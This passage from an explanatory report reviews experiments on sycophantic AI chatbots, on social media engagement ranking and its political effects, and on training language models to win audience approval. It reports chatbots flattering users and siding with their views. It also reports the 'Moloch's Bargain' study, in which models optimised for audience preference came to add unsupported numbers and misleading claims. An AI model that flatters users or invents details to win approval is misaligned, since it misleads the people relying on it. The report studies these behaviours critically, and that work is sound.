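| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forgery | no figure | 47% |

In the study's headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This must mean percentage points, because the average includes the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had condemned. The models' 51% rate on these posts therefore shows how often they excuse people whom others blame, not how often they excuse people in general.

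The rates also cover only replies that took a clear position. For general advice, the median model gave 885 such replies, less than a third of the total. A chatbot that mostly avoids judgment but approves when it does judge would get a high score.

Newer models still tend to side with the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each message described a practical decision and the way the user was leaning. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. On average, each model also agreed with the user and flattered more than it criticized. This slant has shown no significant trend since 2024, and letting three of the models reason for longer made little difference.

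These messages contained almost nothing about the user's identity. Chatbots now often have access to earlier conversations and stated preferences, which can make it easier to tailor agreement. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested the effect of such information on nine models. They found that it brought the models' responses closer to the user emotionally, but its effect on their independence of judgment depended on the role the model played.

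### Effects on quarrels and political opinions

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, to test how an AI's agreement affects the person who receives it. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, then read an AI reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

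| Experiment | Feeling in the right, affirming vs. disapproving model | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the warmth of the style | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which is the more realistic setting. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones. One likely reason for this difference is that affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and whether participants believed a human had written it, made no detectable difference to their judgments.

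Participants nonetheless trusted the affirming model more, rated its answers higher and were about 13% more willing to return to it. According to Stanford Report, they also judged both kinds of model equally objective, so they may not have recognized the flattery, which would make it hard to correct for.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral condition and compared only affirmation with disapproval, because people often took a noncommittal reply as quiet approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical model making people more willing to apologize, and the figures don't show whether an affirming chatbot leaves people worse off than if they had consulted nobody.

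*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three further experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with the ordinary model. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183, used models from three companies and separated validation from the presentation of facts.

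Talking to the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to the challenging ones made them less so. If this happens to both supporters and opponents of gun control, ideological polarization grows. Participants also rated themselves further above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy after talking to a validating chatbot.

In the third experiment, one-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A company could therefore remove the compliments from its chatbot and still leave most of its effect on political attitudes. People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and considered them unbiased, but they saw the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

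### Sycophantic advice that narrowed differences

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment whose result few experts expected. They had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of thirty used in earlier economics research, including investing, saving, estimating taxes and choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once, talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot that imitated ordinary ChatGPT, or talked with a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

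The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as about 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. The share for the more sycophantic version was 77%. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, about a fifth, and both groups moved toward the middle by similar amounts. The more sycophantic version did not significantly widen or narrow the gap.

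The estimated effect was toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence of divergence. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. However, the survey had first drawn their attention to sycophancy, which may have encouraged that answer.

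The information people received appears to explain the result. On tasks with a correct answer, people who talked with the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors, and choices converged more when the conversation contained more objective facts. A slanted adviser that still devotes 38% of its arguments to the other side may mention something the user had overlooked.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also discount flattery they expect. Someone used to hearing six arguments in every ten support their view learns little from hearing six again, but would take four as a warning. This fits their findings that the unusually sycophantic version canceled the benefit and that people who used AI less than once a week converged less. These comparisons are partly correlational, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

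### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in subject, in how strongly the chatbot agreed, and in what the researchers compared it with. In a fourth experiment, described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them, while a chatbot provided further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even.

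| Study | Subject | Comparison | Chatbot under instructions to agree | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Disapproving chatbot | More conviction, less repair | Not tested on people |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political opinions | Chat about pets | More extreme and certain | No effect on attitudes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions | No chat | No significant effect | Gap narrowed by a fifth |
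| Batista and Griffiths | A number rule | Random examples (29.5% found the rule) | 11.8% found the rule | 5.9% found the rule |

The entry on the ordinary chatbot in politics comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who report that Rathje and colleagues found that standard models did not affect attitudes. That finding removes much of the apparent conflict. The political harm appeared when researchers instructed a chatbot to validate people, and Conlon and Schwardmann's own validating version was more sycophantic than any of the 102 models they tested. A chatbot with such instructions is an example of what a company or campaign could build, but it is weaker evidence about the chatbots most people use.

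But chatbots can behave much the same by default as when they are instructed to be sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues matched their affirming live-chat model to the endorsement rates of commercial systems, so its behavior was not exaggerated. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, a challenging or an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and on how hard people thought. In Batista and Griffiths's number task, the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses.

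Batista and Griffiths explain their result as a problem of sampling. If someone guesses that the numbers rise by two, the chatbot might offer 8, 10 and 12. It chose those numbers to match the guess, so they give no new information about the true rule. A person who mistakes such examples for independent evidence grows more confident without getting closer to the truth, even if they reason perfectly from what they see. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model with a similar result, in which each hunch the chatbot validates leads to a bolder version, which it also validates.

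These models differ from Conlon and Schwardmann's mainly in what the user is assumed to know. Users can discount a chatbot's evidence only if they realize it was selected to please them. Findings on whether users realize this are mixed. Participants in the political experiments saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased, but behavior in the thirty decisions was consistent with at least some discounting.

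The amount of new information a chatbot provides may matter more. It can give someone useful information about a tax schedule or an investment, even in a flattering tone. In the number task, it could contribute only examples, and they were the wrong ones. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account of the other person. Most adults have heard the main arguments about abortion or guns, so a brief balanced reply may add little, but a stream of facts for one side can still give them more to argue with.

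No study has directly tested whether chatbots moderate choices but harden opinions, as these results might suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and nonmoral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. One task asked about support for an invented policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation, but few people have an identity tied to such a policy. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm in "identity-laden domains." A direct test would apply the same design to abortion and gun control, with an ordinary chatbot, a no-chat group and a decision that costs participants money, such as a donation.

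Findings about users' preferences also look less contradictory given that the studies compared different things. Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues offered people agreement or opposition, and people liked agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann offered ordinary or increased sycophancy, and people found the increased version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Companies may therefore have little commercial reason to make chatbots either more flattering than they are or more willing to challenge users.

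All of these experiments were short. Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. Calacci regards the prevalence figures from Cheng and colleagues as "a bit of a floor." Someone who discusses the same grievance with a chatbot for months may learn to discount its praise or come to rely on it.

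## Engagement ranking on social media

The training for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which flattered users, rewarded answers that people had approved with a click. Social media companies have used clicks for much longer to train the systems that decide which posts people see. Even without a rule about hostility or politics, a ranking algorithm can favor hostile posts if people react to them more, or in ways the company weights more heavily.

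### From predicted actions to a ranking

For each post that might appear in a user's feed, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × probability that the user takes it)

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a repost 5. The model makes these predictions for two posts about the same tax bill, a neutral one and one that insults the bill's supporters:

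| Post | Like | Reply | Repost | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Hostile | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 + 0.50 + 0.15 | 0.71 |

The hostile post ranks first, although the model predicts fewer likes for it. Replies account for 0.40 of the 0.46 difference in score, and the formula counts a reply that denounces the post the same as one that praises it.

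A company can reverse this order by changing the weights, but it may have to change several. If it counted only likes, the neutral post would lead by 0.10 to 0.06. If it only set the reply weight to zero, the hostile post would still lead by 0.21 to 0.15, because people also repost it more. The company would also have to lower the repost weight below 2. Posts are sorted by score and many users never scroll far, so even a small difference in score can become a large difference in audience.

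In 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to favor posts likely to start conversations among friends and family. After the change, comments and reshares counted for much more than likes. Documents leaked in 2021 showed that some of the company's researchers had warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage.

### The weights X has published

X, formerly Twitter, has made much of its current ranker public. In January 2026 it released code for a model with the same architecture as Grok-1, an early xAI language model, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Documentation that X published in May describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, which is the rule above. On August 13 the company added the weights it was using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them, including these:

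| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply, quote, or sending the post in a private message | 5 |
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a correction the next day. The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. On average, a viewer is more than a thousand times as likely to like a post as to report it, so expected reports lower a typical score by less than half the amount that expected likes raise it.

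With these weights, the neutral post in the example scores 0.11 and the hostile one 0.31, so the order stays the same. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, but a stranger's hostile post would still rank first, with 0.23. If the model predicted that five more viewers in a thousand would press "not interested" on the hostile post than on the neutral one, the hostile post would lose 0.22 and drop to second place. Negative feedback can therefore strongly reduce the ranking of hostile posts, but only if people use the button, and those who reply to an infuriating post instead of dismissing it push its score up.

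X changes the weights often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026, the commentator Mick reports that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies no longer add to such a post's score. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force, because the public code leaves out the last switch.

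The formula Twitter first published appeared to leave out passive signals, such as how long a user pauses on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this, because people often can't help staring at material they would never share. The current model does predict prolonged viewing, among many other actions, and this change may work against calmer feeds.

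### Does hostility draw more engagement?

The weights alone don't determine which posts rank highest, because the score also depends on how people behave. The example assumed that people reply to hostile posts far more often, and a good deal of research points that way. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of Congress, who got vastly more engagement for attacking the other party than for describing their legislative work. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment that found a causal link between toxic content and engagement.

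However, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts drew more than other posts. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, compared posts within the feeds of more than a thousand X users.

The studies may disagree partly because they compared different kinds of posts. An announcement about a water bill is likely to draw less engagement than an attack on the other party, but a moderate post may still be lively. Total engagement also partly reflects earlier ranking, because a post that the algorithm has shown to more people gets more reactions of every kind. A study of users' values suggests that the kind of reaction matters too.

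Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants completed a survey of their values, such as tolerance or dominance, and installed a browser extension that recorded two feeds: "For You," which the algorithm selects and ranks, and "Following," which contains posts from accounts they followed. The researchers labeled the values each post expressed. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them.

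Replies appear to be the reason. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that people mostly liked and reposted, which brought them more of the same, but replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them. The published weights show how this could happen. If the August 2026 weights had applied in 2024 and every other interaction had been a like, replies would have contributed 42% of the total score.

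The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told Gault that X may have more right-wing material, or that Democrats may be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike, but declined to choose between these explanations. The study was observational, so it can't show that replying caused the mismatch. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026) that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said X has since adjusted the algorithm and cut recommendations of such "ragebait" about tenfold.

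### Ranking by what users say they want

Epstein explains in Stanford HAI's *Your "For You" Algorithm Disagrees With You* that companies treat engagement as a sign of interest largely because it is easy to measure. A more direct method is to ask people about the posts. Milli and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the first ten from a chronological feed of the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order, judged each one's politics, emotions and hostility to the other side, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. Some took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 sessions.

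| Political tweets that | Chronological | Algorithm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% | 1.19 |
| expressed hostility to a political out-group | 38% | 46% | 1.21 |
| came from the user's own side | 48% | 50% | 1.04 |
| came from the opposing side | 11% | 16% | 1.45 |

The algorithm amplified hostility by about a fifth compared with a chronological list. Most of the hostility was already in the chronological list, in posts by accounts that people had chosen to follow. When GPT-4, rather than the participants, labeled the posts, the results were qualitatively the same.

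The algorithm increased posts from the other side by a larger factor than posts from the user's own side, which doesn't fit the common picture of a feed that surrounds people with agreement. After reading a tweet the algorithm had chosen, participants felt worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the chronological tweets, and slightly better about their own. Much of what users see from the other side may be posts that anger them, which agrees with what Epstein and colleagues found a year and a half later. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings immediately after each tweet, though, so their study doesn't show how long the feelings last.

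Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm only slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it chose lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter had found in internal tests that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform, so people can spend more time on a feed even when they say they are less satisfied with it.

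Platforms could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they wanted less, then keeping the ten highest-scoring of roughly twenty tweets. The resulting feeds contained less anger and hostility than those chosen by Twitter's algorithm, but nearly all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side did not.

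Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make an echo chamber stronger while making the feed more pleasant. Milli and colleagues found a partial solution, which was to break ties between tweets with the same score in favor of those without hostility. Many tweets were tied, and the resulting feed satisfied people just as well, contained much less divisive material and did not reinforce the echo chamber. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had already picked for engagement. If a platform searched all its posts, it might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

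### Switching the algorithm off and on

None of this establishes that feeds change what people believe or feel over months. In the largest tests, run with Meta during the 2020 US election, changing the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users had no detectable effect on polarization. Switching users to a chronological feed did change the political content they saw and led them to use the platforms less. Removing political ads for some users also had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

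Ranking could affect politics even if switching it off has no measurable effect, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*. If an algorithm has already changed people in a lasting way, switching it off won't reverse the change. Detecting such an effect requires switching the algorithm on for people who haven't been using it.

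In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, which made the experiment possible. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, asked which feed they had been using and paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks between July and September. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the algorithmic feed, the default, and 1,206 on the chronological one. These two groups formed separate experiments, and the smaller one tested the effect of switching the algorithm on.

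| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican priorities endorsed | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
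| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off was. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimate for switching off was 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, based on three times as many people, so it is unlikely that noise in the data hid a full reversal of 0.12.

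The content of the feeds helps explain the direction of the effect. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3.1% more common. Posts from political activists were 27.4% more common, and posts from news organizations were 58.1% less common. Entertainment posts were also more common, so the algorithm did not promote only political content.

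The accounts people followed help explain why the change persisted. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. After the experiment, posts by conservative accounts would have made up a larger share of their chronological feeds than of the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, by 9 percentage points (a 60% increase). Someone who follows an activist because of a recommendation keeps seeing that activist's posts after the recommendations stop. This supports the objection that a chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline.

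Neither switch changed affective polarization, or how much the groups dislike each other. The views of Republicans and independents seem to have moved most, while those of Democrats hardly moved, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If this difference is real, the algorithm widened the gap between the groups' positions (ideological polarization).

The main doubt about the smaller experiment is that its participants had rejected the default algorithmic feed in favor of the chronological one. They were somewhat older and better educated than people on the algorithmic feed, and used X more for serious news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on such traits, the results held. The groups could still differ in ways the survey didn't capture, such as a desire for control, and people who had avoided the algorithm might react to it more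 strongly than others once did. The conservative tilt is also a finding about one platform at one time, and another company's algorithm could promote liberal content or content from both sides.

### Moving hostile posts down or up

Switching between feeds changes many things at once. Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) left X's algorithm in place and moved only hostile political posts. They used a language model to check every political post in a participant's feed for eight features, including contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a biased view of facts. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up a third of the political posts that participants saw and 10.6% of all posts.

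The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. For the first three days, participants saw their usual feeds. For the next seven, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others, while control groups still saw posts in the usual order. The extra posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the recipient's politics.

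| Change | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party, 0 to 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91.2% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The two results were in the expected directions, and Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that they differed between parties. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about five points out of 100 when the posts disappeared and rose by about the same amount when more appeared. These emotional effects did not show up in the survey after the experiment.

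However, the confidence intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be from negligible to four degrees or more. Oddly, removing nine tenths of the hostile posts had an effect about as large as adding a quarter more. Perhaps people had grown used to the normal level and noticed an increase, or perhaps attacks on the other party do more damage than the mixed hostility that the first group stopped seeing. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

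The changes had no measurable effect on time spent, reposts or likes. If this held over a longer period, a company could reduce hostility with little loss of engagement. The result also means X was showing people posts that made them feel colder toward the other party without clearly increasing engagement.

### Bridging-based ranking

A platform can also promote posts that appeal to groups that usually disagree, which is called bridging-based ranking. Suppose an attack on a Republican senator would please 30% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans, while a post about a town rebuilding after a flood would please 12% and 10%. If there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, ranking by average approval puts the attack first, by 16% to 11%. Ranking by the lower of the two rates puts the flood post first, by 10% to 2%.

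Researchers have tested such rules on simulated social networks of AI agents, which a later section covers. Stray and colleagues tested them on people. They assigned 9,386 Americans to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The team chose two of the alternatives, and the other three came from a competition. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election.

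| Ranker | What it did | Effect on the polarization index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives broke with type | Not significant |
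| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 standard deviations |

All five estimates pointed toward less polarization. The researchers had planned in advance to pool the rankers, and the pooled effect was 0.027 standard deviations on an index that combines the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people would be with friends from the other party. The 1.5-degree narrowing mentioned earlier is the pooled effect on the thermometer alone. Part of that narrowing came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, so their feelings toward the other party warmed by less than 1.5 degrees.

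The ranker that both raised kind posts and lowered toxic ones had a significant effect, while the one that only raised kind posts did not. But the difference between the two rankers was not significant, so these results don't establish that lowering toxic posts works and raising kind ones doesn't. Add News reduced polarization without demoting anything, although, surprisingly, the added news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news.

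The team measured ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three, but none on empathy for the other side or support for political violence. If the ten outcomes were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold, so the polarization finding would be weak evidence on its own. It is more credible because Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect with a different method. In an earlier experiment, subscribing to news outlets from the other side also had a similar effect, reducing polarization by about one degree.

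The other two significant effects were on time spent and satisfaction. People in the experimental groups spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues take the result for X as evidence that platforms have not already found the best possible trade-off between profit and social benefit. However, one bridging ranker, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X.

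Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both introduced posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed political posts to make room. A feed can apparently reduce polarization while leaving people less happy with the feed itself. One response is to let users set the balance themselves. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that shows users how it ranks posts and lets them change the ranking. This respects people's wishes, but Milli and colleagues' simulation suggests that many users would start by removing posts from their political opponents.

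### Why the experiments disagree

The results differ largely because the experiments removed different amounts of hostile material. In Milli and colleagues' data, a chronological feed cut the hostile share of political tweets from 46% to 38%, a reduction of about a sixth. Piccardi and colleagues removed more than nine tenths of the hostile material. If warmth toward the other party rose in proportion to the amount removed, switching to a chronological feed would raise it by about 0.4 degrees, too little for most experiments to detect. This estimate is rough because it mixes two definitions of hostility and applies results from X to Facebook, but it shows that the Meta studies and Piccardi and colleagues can both be right.

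Not all the evidence fits the assumption that polarization rises in proportion to exposure to hostile posts. Adding 23% more hostile posts made people feel 2.5 degrees colder toward the opposing party in a week, and Twitter's algorithm raised the hostile share by a similar amount, 21%. If the effect were proportional, switching the algorithm on should have increased affective polarization in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, but it didn't. X may have changed its algorithm between February and July 2023, and the algorithm also added entertainment, which could have offset the hostility. Or the true effect of the added posts may be near the small end of its confidence interval.

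The effect on policy opinions depends on whether the algorithm is being switched on or off. All the Meta participants had used the platforms' algorithms before the study, and they kept the friends and pages that those algorithms had helped them find. Gauthier and colleagues propose that this is why turning the algorithm off changed nothing. Their explanation fits experiments in which people left Facebook altogether and so also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed. One such experiment in 2018 reduced political polarization. But the explanation remains a hypothesis for Facebook and Instagram, where nobody has tested switching the algorithm on.

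The studies also measured different outcomes. Most people's views on whether an investigation is acceptable are newer and less settled than their dislike of a party, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too rigid to shift in seven weeks. That can't be the full explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues shifted them in one week. A targeted change may shift feelings that a general change doesn't affect.

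Differences in length do not clearly explain the differences in results. The shortest experiment had the largest effect on the thermometer, but its final survey came the day after the treatment ended, when the posts were still fresh in participants' minds. Stray and colleagues still found an effect over several months, though a smaller one. It could be smaller because people adapt, or because milder changes to three platforms have a weaker effect than removing nearly all hostile posts from one.

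### How large the effects are

The effects on dislike between parties are small, since 1.5 degrees is less than 4% of the 2016 gap of about 41 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues equate their one-week result to about three years of rising polarization, which is also accurate because the gap has grown slowly over decades. Much of that growth predates social media, so feeds can't be its main cause.

Other methods of reducing polarization have larger effects per person. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which such interventions shifted feeling thermometer scores by 5.4 degrees on average, but most were single sessions with uncertain lasting effects. A platform can apply a new ranking to all its users at once and keep it running. Their experiment also changed rankings only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so it affected only part of what participants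 saw.

The shift in political opinions on X is larger in practical terms. Five to seven people in a hundred gave a different answer about Trump or Zelensky, which could matter in a close election if it also changed their votes. It is unknown whether it did, and the party people identified with didn't shift.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so they miss any effect of ranking on what people write. Members of Congress who get far more attention for attacks than for legislation have a reason to attack, and their attacks then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues note that comparing the algorithm with a chronological feed therefore understates its influence. Stray and colleagues expect a change for all users to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, because politicians and journalists would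 adapt to it. They may be right, but some politicians and journalists would probably learn to write posts that merely score well on a bridging measure, as others have learned to write posts just to get replies. To find out, a platform would have to change the ranking for entire regions or circles of friends and compare what people there wrote afterward.

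## Training and prompting models to win over an audience

Politicians and advertisers learn by trial and error which messages work. A company or campaign can train a language model in much the same way within hours. The model writes several messages, an audience picks the one it likes best, and developers train the model further on the winners. The model can learn to lie or insult people without anyone asking it to. If messages with an invented detail win slightly more often than honest ones, the trained model will invent more details.

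The effect is easy to calculate for the simplest method, which compares two drafts and keeps the winner. Suppose a share p of the model's drafts contain an invented detail, and such a draft beats an honest one with probability w. Then

share among the winners = p² + 2 × p × (1 − p) × w

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts contain an invention, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. With p = 5% and w = 60%, 5.95% of the winning drafts contain an invention, a relative increase of 19%. If the model learns to write like the winners and the developers repeat the process ten times, the share reaches 25%. If readers spot inventions and dislike them, w is below 50% and the share falls. But someone reading a sales pitch for a product they have never seen usually can't spot the inventions.

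### Simulated shoppers, voters and social media users

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts in all three settings included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. Each setting had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

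For each source, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on both messages and chose one. In one training method, "rejection fine-tuning," the model trained only on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. In the other, "text feedback," the model also learned to predict the 20 comments, from which it could learn what readers had liked. Afterward, the trained models competed with their untrained versions, and GPT-4o checked the messages for faults.

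In the headline results, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are points above an even split, so 6.3% means that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The increases in faults are relative to starting rates that were often low. The sales and election pairs also combine different training runs. The 4.9% gain in votes, for example, comes from Llama and the 22.3% increase in disinformation from Qwen. Taking both figures from the same run gives:

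| Setting, model and method | Choices won | Fault | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misleading claim | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Election, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Number not in the source | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Number not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Number not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

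The largest increase was from 17 faulty posts out of 1,024 to about 49, while the sales task produced about three more misleading pitches. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they won more likes, but it still added unsupported numbers more often than the trained Qwen did.

"Disinformation" is too strong a word for this fault. The checker flagged only numbers or statistics that were missing from the source, so it would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere and miss an invented quotation. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model wrote that 80 people had died, which is misinformation, but nothing suggests the error was deliberate.

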